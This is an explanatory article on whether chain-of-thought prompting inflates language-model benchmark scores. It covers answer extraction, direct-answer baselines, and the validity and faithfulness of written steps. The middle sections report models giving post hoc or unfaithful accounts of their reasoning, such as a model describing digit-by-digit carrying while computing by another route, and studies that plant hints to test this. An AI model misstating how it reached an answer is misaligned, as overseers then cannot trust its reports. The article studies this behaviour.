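# Does chain-of-thought prompting inflate benchmark scores without reflecting reasoning, and how should evaluators account for it?

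## What is chain-of-thought prompting, and what would it mean for it to inflate a score?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before its final answer. Researchers took up the practice under that name in 2022. They tried it mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, and found that large models often scored higher when they wrote steps first. On some mathematics benchmarks, the score more than doubled. People still disagree about what the extra points measure. The gain could come from work the model does through the written steps, ability it already had, a weak comparison, cues in the prompt or material in its training data.

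### From a question to a score

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) includes a question from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May, and the model has to give the total. An evaluator puts the question into a prompt, perhaps with an instruction or some worked examples, and the model writes a reply. A small program then searches the reply for an answer, here a number, and compares it with the correct answer, 72. Accuracy is the percentage of questions on which the two match.

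In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out steps before its final answer, but the usual scoring grades only the answer. A model that halves 48 to get 24, adds the two numbers and writes 72 gets the same mark as one that writes only 72, or one that writes nonsense and then 72.

The way an evaluator extracts the model's answer can change how much chain-of-thought prompting appears to help. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, prompted the model twice, first for the steps and then for the answer, with a closing phrase that suited the type of question. Their program kept the first text in the right format, so a reply of "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. When they used a plain "The answer is" as the closing phrase on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy without steps rose from 12.7% to 54.3%, while accuracy with steps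 fell slightly, from 54.8% to 52.3%. Guessing gets about half of such questions right, so 12.7% cannot have measured what the model was able to work out. An evaluator who used the first phrase would report that writing steps added 42 percentage points, while one who used the second would report a loss of 2.

Newer models have the same problem. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked a large Qwen model for direct answers, without written steps, inside a box that their scoring program could find. In 31,129 of 38,251 replies on GSM8K, the model gave only the answer, without the box. A strict scorer could not read those replies, so for their larger models the researchers used one that also accepts a correct answer in the wrong format.

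Five benchmarks carry much of the debate:

- **GSM8K** holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems, roughly 1,000 of them for testing. According to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- **MATH** consists of competition mathematics problems. Many evaluators run a 500-question subset, MATH-500.
- **BIG-Bench Hard** is a collection of 27 tasks in logic and language that earlier models did badly on when they answered directly.
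- **MMLU** asks multiple-choice questions across dozens of school, university and professional subjects. Many need recall more than derivation: Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, cite one that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof.
- **GPQA** has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the natural sciences.

### The first results

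In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight example questions before the one they wanted answered, each with a short solution they had written by hand in ordinary language. The comparison prompt gave example questions with only their answers. Prompting with worked solutions is called few-shot chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting because the prompt contains a few examples, and it involves no retraining. Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question, which is called zero-shot CoT prompting.

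The difference between the two accuracies is the CoT gain, in percentage points:

| Source | Model | Benchmark | Direct answer | With CoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues (few-shot) | PaLM 540B | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |
| | GPT-3 175B | GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| | GPT-3 6.7B | GSM8K | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| | PaLM 540B | SingleOp (one-step problems) | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0 |
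| Kojima and colleagues (zero-shot) | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% | +30.3 |
| | GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic) | 17.7% | 78.7% | +61.0 |

The number after each model name is its count of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in billions. Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3 are both long out of date. At the time, 56.9% on GSM8K was slightly above the previous best of 55%, which came from a specially trained GPT-3 with a second model checking its solutions. The gains appeared in large models on problems with several steps. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. Worked examples also beat the bare instruction. In Kojima and colleagues' runs, text-davinci-002 reached 48.7% on GSM8K with eight examples.

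Kojima and colleagues described the models as "decent zero-shot reasoners", but Wei and colleagues, who had also run controls on what the steps contained, left open whether the network was "actually" reasoning.

### Models that write steps by default

In 2022, an evaluator had to ask a model to write out its steps. Developers have since built reasoning models, which they train to write a long chain of thought by default. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces chains of thought to two origins: explicit instructions to think step by step, and reward signals or examples that favour step-by-step answers. An evaluator can test the effect of an instruction by removing it, but behaviour learned in training is harder to remove.

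It may now be impossible to test the leading models without step-by-step reasoning. Ariel and colleagues note that the current flagships of three leading developers reason by default and no longer let users switch reasoning off. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, every Claude model from the Claude 5 generation on writes steps by default, though it may skip them on a simple request. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 don't let users turn the steps off, but some models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, do so at all but the top effort settings, which control how much work goes into a reply.

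Workarounds for getting a direct answer also fail. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that a line asking for a direct answer did not stop Fable 5.2 from writing steps at medium effort and above. The interface rejects a request in which the user has begun the model's reply. Under a tight length limit, the model can use its whole allowance on steps and leave no answer. An evaluator measuring the CoT gain for such a model therefore has no clean direct-answer score to subtract.

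Outsiders also cannot read the steps in full, because Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought. Users get either a summary written by a different model or nothing. This affects anyone studying the steps, though it hardly matters for measuring how often the answers are right.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who sees a score rise from 17.9% to 56.9% might draw three conclusions. The first is that writing steps raises accuracy. An evaluator can test this with only the answer key, by comparing two runs over many questions. The second is that the steps are valid, meaning that they are correct and lead to the answer. To test this, a person or program must check the steps. The third is that the steps are faithful, meaning that they truly report what produced the answer. Even a careful reading of flawless steps cannot establish this, because faithfulness depends on how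 the text relates to the computation behind it.

A problem from Wei and colleagues' appendix shows how the three differ. Thirty-six penguins are sunbathing. A third of them go for a swim and another third go into a cave to eat. How many are still sunbathing? In a good solution, a third of 36 is 12, and subtracting 12 twice from 36 leaves 12.

LaMDA, another Google model, was asked how many penguins were left on the snow. It worked out that 12 were swimming and 12 were in the cave, then answered 12 without subtracting anything. The answer was right because the number left on the snow happened to equal the number in the water. The researchers labelled the solution "correct by chance", but it still earned a full mark. A step can also be plainly wrong without affecting the later ones. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a model that added 7 to the wrong quantity. That quantity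 and the right one were both 0, so every later value was correct.

Suppose instead that a model writes that a third of 36 is 13, then subtracts 12 from 36 twice and gets 12. Following the text literally would give 10, so the model must have corrected the error outside the text. Barez and colleagues call this pattern silent error correction. In their example, a model first computes the long side of a triangle as 16, then correctly uses 13. The written steps are invalid and also leave out part of what produced the answer.

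Now suppose the prompt mentions in passing that the answer is 12, or the training data contained this very problem with its solution. The model may write a valid derivation of the right answer even though it would have answered 12 whatever the derivation contained. The steps are then a post hoc explanation, meaning text that justifies an answer the model reached some other way. Researchers have planted such hints to test whether models mention them. Barez and colleagues recount a milder mismatch that occurred without a hint, in an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the model's internal computation resembled a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When the researchers asked for its method, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, which is valid but not a full account of the method it used.

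Faithful steps can be wrong as well. A model might take "another third" to mean a third of the penguins that remain, subtract 12 and then 8, and answer 16. If that misreading is what produced the 16, the text is an honest record of a mistake. Nwadike and colleagues make the same separation: a written trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. Usage varies here. Barez and colleagues ask four things of a faithful explanation:

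- each step matters to the conclusion;
- the conclusion depends on the steps;
- the account omits nothing critical;
- the reasoning is sound.

They concede that the last is not strict, since a model can reason badly. If faithfulness required soundness, an accurate record of a model's mistaken reasoning would count as unfaithful, which seems like a less useful definition.

Steps can also be valid and faithful without improving accuracy. PaLM solved 94.1% of one-step problems without steps, which left little room for even good steps to help, and it solved the same percentage with them.

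### Inflated compared with what?

A score is inflated when it overstates the ability someone claims it measures, so the same score can be fair under one claim and inflated under another. PaLM scored 56.9% on GSM8K when it was given eight worked examples and could write out intermediate steps before answering. Barring scoring errors, that is a fair measure of how often it solves those test questions under those conditions. It is far too high as a measure of what PaLM can do without writing, since the model scored 17.9% when it answered directly. Similarly, allowing rough paper in an exam inflates a student's mark only if the exam was meant to test mental arithmetic.

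The 56.9% might also be used to estimate how well PaLM would do on word problems in general. That estimate can be too high if the training data contain test questions or their answers, which is called contamination, because the model may recall answers instead of solving the problems. Nwadike and colleagues describe a milder form, in which a model has trained on many similar problems. They suggest that a model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions may have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may answer the next by completing a familiar pattern. If someone treats the score as the share of problems that PaLM reasons through correctly, every answer like LaMDA's about the penguins inflates it.

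A benchmark score can also be too low if the model has to answer directly. Wei and colleagues took their results to mean that direct answers give only a lower bound on what a model can do. The direct score is therefore misleading for claims about ordinary use, where the model has room to write.

An evaluator can report a fair score for chain-of-thought prompting and still overstate its gain over direct answering. In the StrategyQA runs, the chain-of-thought score varied by no more than three points between the two closing phrases, and almost all of the 42-point gain came from a direct-answer score that was too low.

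### What "genuine reasoning" might mean

Much of the dispute is over whether CoT gains reflect genuine reasoning, and people use that phrase in at least three senses.

Some people use "reasoning" to mean valid inference, where the conclusion follows from the premises through correct steps. The full penguin solution meets this definition, but LaMDA's does not. A memorised proof would also meet it, because the definition does not depend on where the steps came from.

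Others use "reasoning" to mean generalisation, the ability to handle new cases of the same kind. If the problem had 45 penguins, with a fifth going to swim and another fifth to eat, the answer would be 27. A model that repeated LaMDA's pattern would give the answer 9. By this standard, a model could reason without writing any steps, as long as it kept getting new cases right.

The remaining sense of reasoning is causal, and requires the intermediate results to help produce the answer. If an experimenter changes the first step of the penguin solution to say that a third of 36 is 10 and lets the model continue, a model that uses its steps should subtract 10 twice and arrive at 16. A model that still answers 12 either got its answer elsewhere or corrected the error, and the experimenter would have to find out which. The intermediate results need not be written down. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan,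 Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on models that answer multi-step questions without writing out steps, and distinguishes genuine reasoning from shortcuts by what happens inside the network. In genuine reasoning the model forms an internal representation of the intermediate fact, while in a shortcut it goes straight from the question to an answer it associates with that question.

Nwadike and colleagues propose a definition of reasoning that applies across all three. They treat reasoning as a search through a series of states, in which the solver uses what it has found so far to choose each next step and decide when to stop. The number of steps alone doesn't show whether a solver is reasoning, because a fixed recipe can also be long. By that standard, the penguin example is a weak test of reasoning for any solver that already has the recipe, since the same two subtractions work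 every time.

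## On which tasks does writing out steps raise scores, and by how much?

Writing out steps helps most on mathematics, formal logic and other tasks that require carrying intermediate results from one step to the next. It helps much less on commonsense and factual questions, and it lowers scores on a few tasks. Researchers established this pattern on models from 2024. Later tests mostly show the same pattern, though strong models now often gain only a few points because they get so many questions right without steps.

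### The 2024 survey

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across those three groups, average accuracy rose from 45.5% without steps to 56.9% with them. On all other tasks, it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

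They call a problem symbolic if it translates naturally into a formal system that people agree on, as 12 × 4 does into arithmetic. Several apparent exceptions to the pattern had a symbolic part. BIG-Bench Hard showed the largest gain outside the three groups, and many of its tasks are algorithmic. One of them, Navigate, requires counting steps, though it looks like a test of spatial sense. A few other exceptions, including a set of school science questions, had no such explanation.

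The team also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out steps raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, but made little or no difference on most commonsense and reading questions. Thirteen of the datasets tested knowledge, commonsense or loosely structured reasoning. On these, steps still gave a statistically significant gain in 59 of the 182 model-dataset pairings, after a strict correction for running so many tests. Twenty-six of those gains were on MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

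To see where the MMLU gains from writing out steps came from, Sprague and colleagues sorted the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. The test is crude but informative, because a single MMLU average hides which subjects benefit. However, a question can enter the mathematical group because of what the model wrote. If models tend to write equations when they have found a workable method, the sorting partly selects for correct answers.

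### Planning and execution

A second experiment tested which part of the work the steps help with, planning or execution. In the problem about Natalia's clips, the plan is to halve April's sales and add the result to April's total, and execution means computing 24 and then 72.

Sprague and colleagues had models write the plan as a short Python program, or as logical formulas for logic problems. They then compared three ways of getting from the plan to an answer:

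- the model answered straight from the plan;
- the model worked through the plan step by step in text;
- ordinary software ran the plan.

On many datasets, answering straight from a plan did not capture most of the gain from chain of thought. Models also needed to work through the steps, especially on problems with a lot of arithmetic. Software did better than chain of thought in most settings, and the researchers concluded that chain of thought is a "poor (but universal)" substitute for it. A large gain on GSM8K therefore mostly reflects calculation and bookkeeping that the model could not do reliably in a direct answer.

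### What newer models gain

The models in that survey are now well out of date. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested slightly later models in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report. They used GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and asked each question 25 times per condition. For models without built-in reasoning, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by between 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash), compared with asking for the answer alone.

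The repeated runs also revealed a drawback that a single run would have missed. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right all 25 times fell by 17.2 points when it wrote out steps, even though steps generally raised average accuracy. Both can happen because a hard question might go from 5 correct answers out of 25 to 15, while an easy one slips from 25 to 24 and no longer counts as right every time.

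For reasoning models, the same instruction raised scores by about 3 points on o3-mini and o4-mini and lowered them by 3.3 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models write out steps anyway, so the small differences measure only the effect of the extra instruction. To measure the effect of the steps themselves, several researchers in 2026 tested the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, a setting that some developers provide and usually label "thinking".

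*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) ran two models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) used 100 difficult multiple-choice questions for actuaries, nearly half of them calculations. For *BrainBench* (2026), Tang wrote 100 commonsense puzzles, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested operations on single characters, including checking whether a string reads the same backwards. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a comparison on a much smaller model.

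| Source | Task | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ku | LSAT, logical reasoning | Claude Opus 4 | 94.0% | 97.9% | +3.9 |
| Ku | LSAT, reading comprehension | Claude Opus 4 | 97.5% | 97.8% | +0.2 |
| Schmidt | Actuarial questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 98% | +13 |
| Tang | Commonsense puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 80.3% | +3.0 |
| Tang | Commonsense puzzles | GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.0% | +3.3 |
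| Larni and colleagues | Palindromes, no examples in prompt | Qwen3.6-27B | 91.9% | 95.5% | +3.6 |
| Larni and colleagues | Palindromes, four examples | Qwen3.6-27B | 95.2% | 88.6% | −6.6 |
| *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* | Its own test questions | Qwen-4B | 53.0% | 77.1% | +24.1 |

(Some changes differ by 0.1 from the rounded scores.)

The LSAT results fit the older pattern, at least for Claude Opus 4, whose gain was almost entirely in logical reasoning. Its 3.9-point gain there removed about two-thirds of the errors it made without thinking. GPT-5 gained on both parts, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. Old LSAT questions may have been in the training data, so Ku also used a test published after the models' training cutoffs. On its 77 questions, thinking raised Opus 4's score from 90.9% to 98.7%.

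The 13-point gain on actuarial questions is an outlier. Schmidt compared six pairs and found a mean gain of about 3.5 points, with one pair losing 2. With only 100 questions, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about six points, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance.

Tang's category results need even more caution because each category has only five questions. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points on puzzles about social intent and lowered it by the same amount on puzzles about everyday physics. Tang describes ten runs per question but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. The percentages are consistent with three runs, in which case a 26.7-point change is four responses out of 15.

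Tests on agentic tasks, where a model takes many actions in a row, also suffer from small samples. In one comparison in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a model passed 23 of 45 hard coding tasks with thinking on and 18 with it off. With thinking off, it failed nine tasks it had passed with thinking on, and passed four it had failed. If thinking made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time.

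The added expense, output and time are easier to measure than the gains. In Schmidt's six pairs, thinking multiplied the bill by about 2.5 on average, and by 4.7 for Opus 4.6. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) reports higher scores on most dialogue benchmarks, with 3.7 to 5.5 times as much output. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted how individual people had answered a survey. Thinking took 3 to 21 times as long and changed accuracy by at most 2 points. It also made the predictions correlate somewhat better with the real answers where the models had the most information about each person, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed a benefit.

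A model with thinking off may also write out steps instead of answering directly. Qwen-4B still wrote an average of 1,943 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) with thinking off, far more than an answer needs, so the 24-point gain probably comes from comparing a long chain of thought with a shorter one. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that the lowest setting on one Gemini model still leaves some reasoning on. With thinking on, the average number of reasoning tokens differed about a hundredfold between providers. The same setting can therefore mean very different amounts of reasoning from one provider to another.

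### Where steps lower the score

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked systematically for tasks on which writing out steps lowers scores. Psychologists have found that people do some tasks worse when they put their thinking into words. The team picked six of these tasks and predicted that writing out steps would also lower models' scores on three of them, where the human difficulty seemed to come from language itself or from the habit of looking for general rules.

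In the first task, the model saw 15 strings of letters generated by a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them. When the models wrote out steps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% and Claude 3 Opus's from 70.7% to 62.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose slightly. The largest reported loss, 36.3 points, comes from comparing OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4o answering directly, so it also reflects other differences between the two models.

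The second task was to pick out a face from five candidates who all fitted the same verbal description. All six models scored lower when they wrote out steps, and GPT-4o dropped from 64.0% to 51.2%. People who describe a face tend to list separate features, although recognition depends more on how the features are arranged.

The third task shows most clearly how steps might do harm. A model had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it exactly. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it wrote steps first. With steps, it got stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions. The researchers argue that verbal reasoning makes the model favour a simple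 general rule, even though the correct labels are already in the prompt.

On the other three tasks, the team didn't expect the human problem to carry over to models. People choosing between apartments, for example, had to remember dozens of facts that a model can reread. The published version (2025) describes the effects on these tasks as mixed. GPT-4o improved by about 40 points at spotting contradictions in two of the three sets of sentences, while Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 5. Comparing models with people helps identify risky tasks, but it doesn't predict what every model will do.

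Newer work also finds lower scores on some image tasks. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, found average losses of 4.6 points when models located objects in pictures and 4.8 when they counted them, but a gain of 6.1 on visual mathematics. In tests of whether a model can work out what other people believe, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) links longer chains of thought to wrong answers. Limiting the length of the chain reduced the problem, which suggests that length caused some of the errors, though hard questions could also produce both long chains and errors.

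The palindrome result in the table is less settled. Thinking helped Qwen3.6-27B when the prompt had no examples and hurt it when there were one or four. With four examples, most of the loss came from the model rejecting real palindromes. Larni and colleagues suspect that the chain of thought interferes with a task the model can already do, but they point out that turning thinking on or off also changes the formatting around the prompt and the output's length.

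### Matching the computing cost

A chain of thought takes more computation than a direct answer, so a difference in their scores may partly reflect the extra computation. For this reason, Sprague and colleagues did not count the 0.7-point difference on non-symbolic tasks as an advantage for chain of thought. They argued that a fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

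Suppose a chain of thought takes five times as much compute as a direct answer. The evaluator could sample five direct answers to each question, with some randomness so they can differ, and take the most common one. If this vote scores as well as the chain of thought, the gain shows only that more compute raises the score. If the chain of thought scores higher, the steps contribute something that repeated attempts do not.

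How much voting helps depends on how often a single attempt is right. For a yes-or-no question with five independent attempts, each correct with probability p, the majority is correct with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

This comes to 68% when p is 60%, but only 32% when p is 40%. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) uses the same kind of model to show that, with enough votes, the result is almost certain to be right when p is above one half and wrong when p is below it. When there are many possible wrong answers, the right answer only has to get more votes than any other.

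Voting is therefore unlikely to explain the large gains on arithmetic. PaLM answered only 17.9% of GSM8K problems correctly without steps, and voting over more attempts would not help on a problem it nearly always gets wrong. But voting over a handful of attempts might well match a gain of 0.7 points.

Voting over several chains of thought can add little to accuracy or even lower it. In Ku's tests, five votes added less than 2 points for the strongest models, because a model that got a question wrong usually gave the same wrong answer every time. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) reports that in small models, voting turned a right answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of prompts. For one Qwen model on MATH-500, voting was 3 points less accurate than a single answer. A fair comparison should therefore also include the single direct answer, in case the vote is the weaker baseline.

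Another option is to give both conditions the same limit on output, but a tight limit can reverse the result. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 87.0% of GSM8K with thinking off and a limit of 256 tokens, but only about 65% with thinking on and a limit of 512. Nearly a third of the problems stayed unsolved at every thinking limit up to 512 tokens. These figures are useful to someone who has to work within such a limit, but they don't show how well the model can solve the problems when it has room to finish.

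### Does a gain on mathematics and logic show reasoning?

Writing out steps seems to help on problems that call for reasoning and not on those that call for recall. The planning experiment supports part of this. If any extra text were enough to raise a score, commonsense questions should have gained about as much as arithmetic. The gains were largest where later lines need values from earlier ones, which fits the view that the model does part of the computation in the steps.

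However, a learned template would produce the same pattern of results. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a model may complete a familiar template after training on thousands of similar problems. Such a model would still have to work out Natalia's May sales before adding them, so writing out steps would help, mainly on problems with intermediate values to carry forward. That would count as reasoning in the causal sense, but not necessarily as generalisation. Sprague and colleagues included a version of GSM8K with larger numbers in case models had memorised the original. This guards against recalled answers but doesn't rule out a template, which would work with larger numbers too.

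A small gain is just as hard to interpret. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4 missed only about ten of Ku's 404 reading questions, so thinking could raise its score only slightly. Some inferences also require keeping track of almost nothing. To see that a rental car has to be driven back to the agency, a solver must notice that the car itself has to get there, but has no intermediate value to write down.

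## How much of the gain depends on how the direct answer was obtained?

The measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting can differ several-fold depending on how the evaluator gets the direct answer. Ariel and colleagues tested Alibaba's commercial model Qwen4-Max on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 2.7 points higher than simply asking the model for a direct answer, and 16.0 points higher than starting the answer for the model and cutting it short. The chain-of-thought score was the same in both comparisons. When only asked for an answer, the model usually wrote out its working anyway, so its "direct" score already included most of the benefit of writing steps.

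### Two kinds of direct answer

An evaluator gets a requested baseline by asking the model for only the final answer, without restricting what it writes. For a forced baseline, the evaluator writes the start of the answer and lets the model add only a few words, too few to write out any steps.

Most researchers have used requested direct answers. Of 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, only four constrained the direct answer. The other 16 asked for the answer alone, showed examples with only their answers, or posed the question without any instruction. These 16 include Wei and colleagues' first results and the Wharton tests. Some of the 20 studied other prompting methods, such as giving the model a persona, so the count is not limited to chain-of-thought research.

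To find out how much the choice matters, the team had each model answer every question in three conditions:

- with chain of thought, using the instruction "Let's think step by step";
- with a request for only the final answer, without any working (the requested baseline);
- with the same request, but with the opening of an answer box already written in the reply and at most 16 more tokens allowed (the forced baseline).

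One MATH-500 problem is to find the number you multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. The answer is 3/2. One Qwen model got this right in 218 tokens with chain of thought. When the researchers asked for only the answer, it still showed its working, used 84 tokens, and was right again. When they forced an answer, it put "10 × 3/2" in the box, which was wrong.

The main panel of 29 open-weight models, with up to 35 billion parameters each, answered all of GSM8K's test questions, the 398 MATH-500 questions with numeric answers, and 25 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The researchers held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, until they had finished the other analyses. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Some answers are long names, so the forced baseline allowed 64 tokens on this benchmark. Because small changes in prompt wording can shift accuracy, the researchers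 drew 24 prompt templates at random, ran every condition under each, and averaged the gains. They then repeated the experiment with six larger models and Qwen4-Max.

### Models write out steps when told not to

The team counted a requested answer as long if it exceeded 16 tokens, the forced baseline's limit. The share of long answers, w, averaged 43% on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K it ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

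A long answer need not contain any reasoning, so the researchers had another model check 2,525 of the requested answers for steps that the question did not already state. At most 1% of short answers contained such a step. Among long answers, 63% contained one on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, while most of the others only added text such as a restatement of the question. w is therefore an upper limit on how often a model reasons. The limit was close to the true rate for Qwen4-Max, since all 80 of its long answers in the sample contained a step.

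These steps improved accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions they answered at length, models were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% when forced to answer directly and 46.9% with chain of thought.

Even when told more firmly not to show working "under any circumstances", models gave long answers to a third of GSM8K questions. With no instruction about working, they did so on practically all of them. Rewording the request changed which of two models gained more from chain-of-thought in 13% of GSM8K pairs when the baseline answer was requested, but in only 1% when it was forced.

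Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found the same behavior in six models with adjustable reasoning modes. They looked for any visible step of inference, however short. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote at least one step in 99.9% of its replies to GSM8K and MATH questions. Telling the models to answer "directly without any reasoning" cut the overall share of replies with a visible step on these questions from 99.7% to 62.0%. It also lowered average accuracy by about 15 points among the five models that could switch thinking off completely.

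The form of the question also affected how often Qwen3-32B included a visible step in its reply. When the team rewrote a set of numerical multiple-choice questions, 37% of replies included one if the model only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 87% did if it chose from options, and 90% did if it had to produce the answer itself.

Training may explain some of this. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that models trained in the standard way to work with or without thinking averaged 1,085 tokens per MATH-500 answer with thinking off. A revised training recipe reduced that to 585 without lowering accuracy.

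Requested baselines therefore contain the most reasoning on open-ended mathematics, where written steps also help most. If anything, this led Sprague and colleagues to underestimate the difference between tasks. In Ariel and colleagues' data, algorithmic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard gained 14.5 points more from written steps than language tasks did under the requested baseline, and 18.2 points more under the forced one.

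### Which models appear to gain most

Models differ greatly in how often they reason in their direct answers, so the baseline changes the order of their gains as well as shrinking them. For every pair of models, Ariel and colleagues checked which one gained more under each baseline. The order reversed for 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard.

Some of those pairs were nearly tied, but many were not. On MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines, and 50 of them still reversed. Switching between two prompt templates reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs. The one-in-five figure could be quite different for other models. When the team resampled whole model families, the intervals ran from as low as 7% to as high as 39%.

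The choice of baseline also affected two broader claims. The first is that larger models gain more from chain of thought. The researchers tested this on eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven series under the requested baseline but only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series under the requested baseline and all eight under the forced one.

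Comparing models by accuracy gave a clearer pattern. On MATH-500, each extra point of forced accuracy was associated with about 1.07 more points of gain over the forced baseline. The corresponding figure for the requested baseline was 0.03, so stronger models gained little more than weaker ones. When the team compared models by an outside capability index instead, gains again rose less steeply under the requested baseline, but the difference was statistically clear only on BIG-Bench Hard.

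The choice of baseline also changes the measured effect of five-shot prompting, which here means showing the model five example questions with only their answers. On GSM8K, the examples lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points under the requested baseline but raised it by 2.9 points under the forced one. The examples mostly stopped models from writing out their working, cutting the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. An evaluator who used only the requested baseline might wrongly conclude that examples make models worse at arithmetic.

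These reversals matter to anyone who uses gains to choose models. Suppose a team can use chain of thought on only a third of its models and will ask the others for a direct answer. On MATH-500, choosing that third by forced-baseline gains instead of requested-baseline gains lowered the gain by 13.1 points per chosen model. The best possible third gained 56.0 points. The opposite mistake, choosing by requested-baseline gains when the other models will be forced to answer directly, lowered the gain by 2.4 to 3.0 points on the three main benchmarks.

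### Estimating one gain from the other

Let C be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, F its forced accuracy and R its requested accuracy. Assume that long requested answers are right as often as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as often as forced answers. Then

R = wC + (1 − w)F,

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

Ariel and colleagues call the right-hand side the corrected gain. It estimates the gain over the requested baseline from the gain over the forced baseline, and calculating w requires only a count of answer lengths.

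For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, w was 0.79 and the gain over the forced baseline was 16.0 points. The corrected gain is 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The observed gain over the requested baseline was 2.7, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9. The model's own unrequested working can thus account for most of the difference between 2.7 and 16.0. The estimate also came close on the other two main benchmarks, where the model answered 100 questions each:

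| Benchmark | Long-answer share (w) | Gain over forced | Corrected gain | Gain over requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 79% | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |

The assumption is only roughly true. Across the panel, long answers on MATH-500 scored about 9 points below chain-of-thought answers to the same questions. Models also wrote long answers more often on harder questions, so the questions they answered briefly were not a typical sample. Even so, ranking by corrected gains instead of forced-baseline gains reduced the number of MATH-500 pairs misordered relative to the requested baseline from 84 to 24, out of 406. On GSM8K the number fell from 83 to 48.

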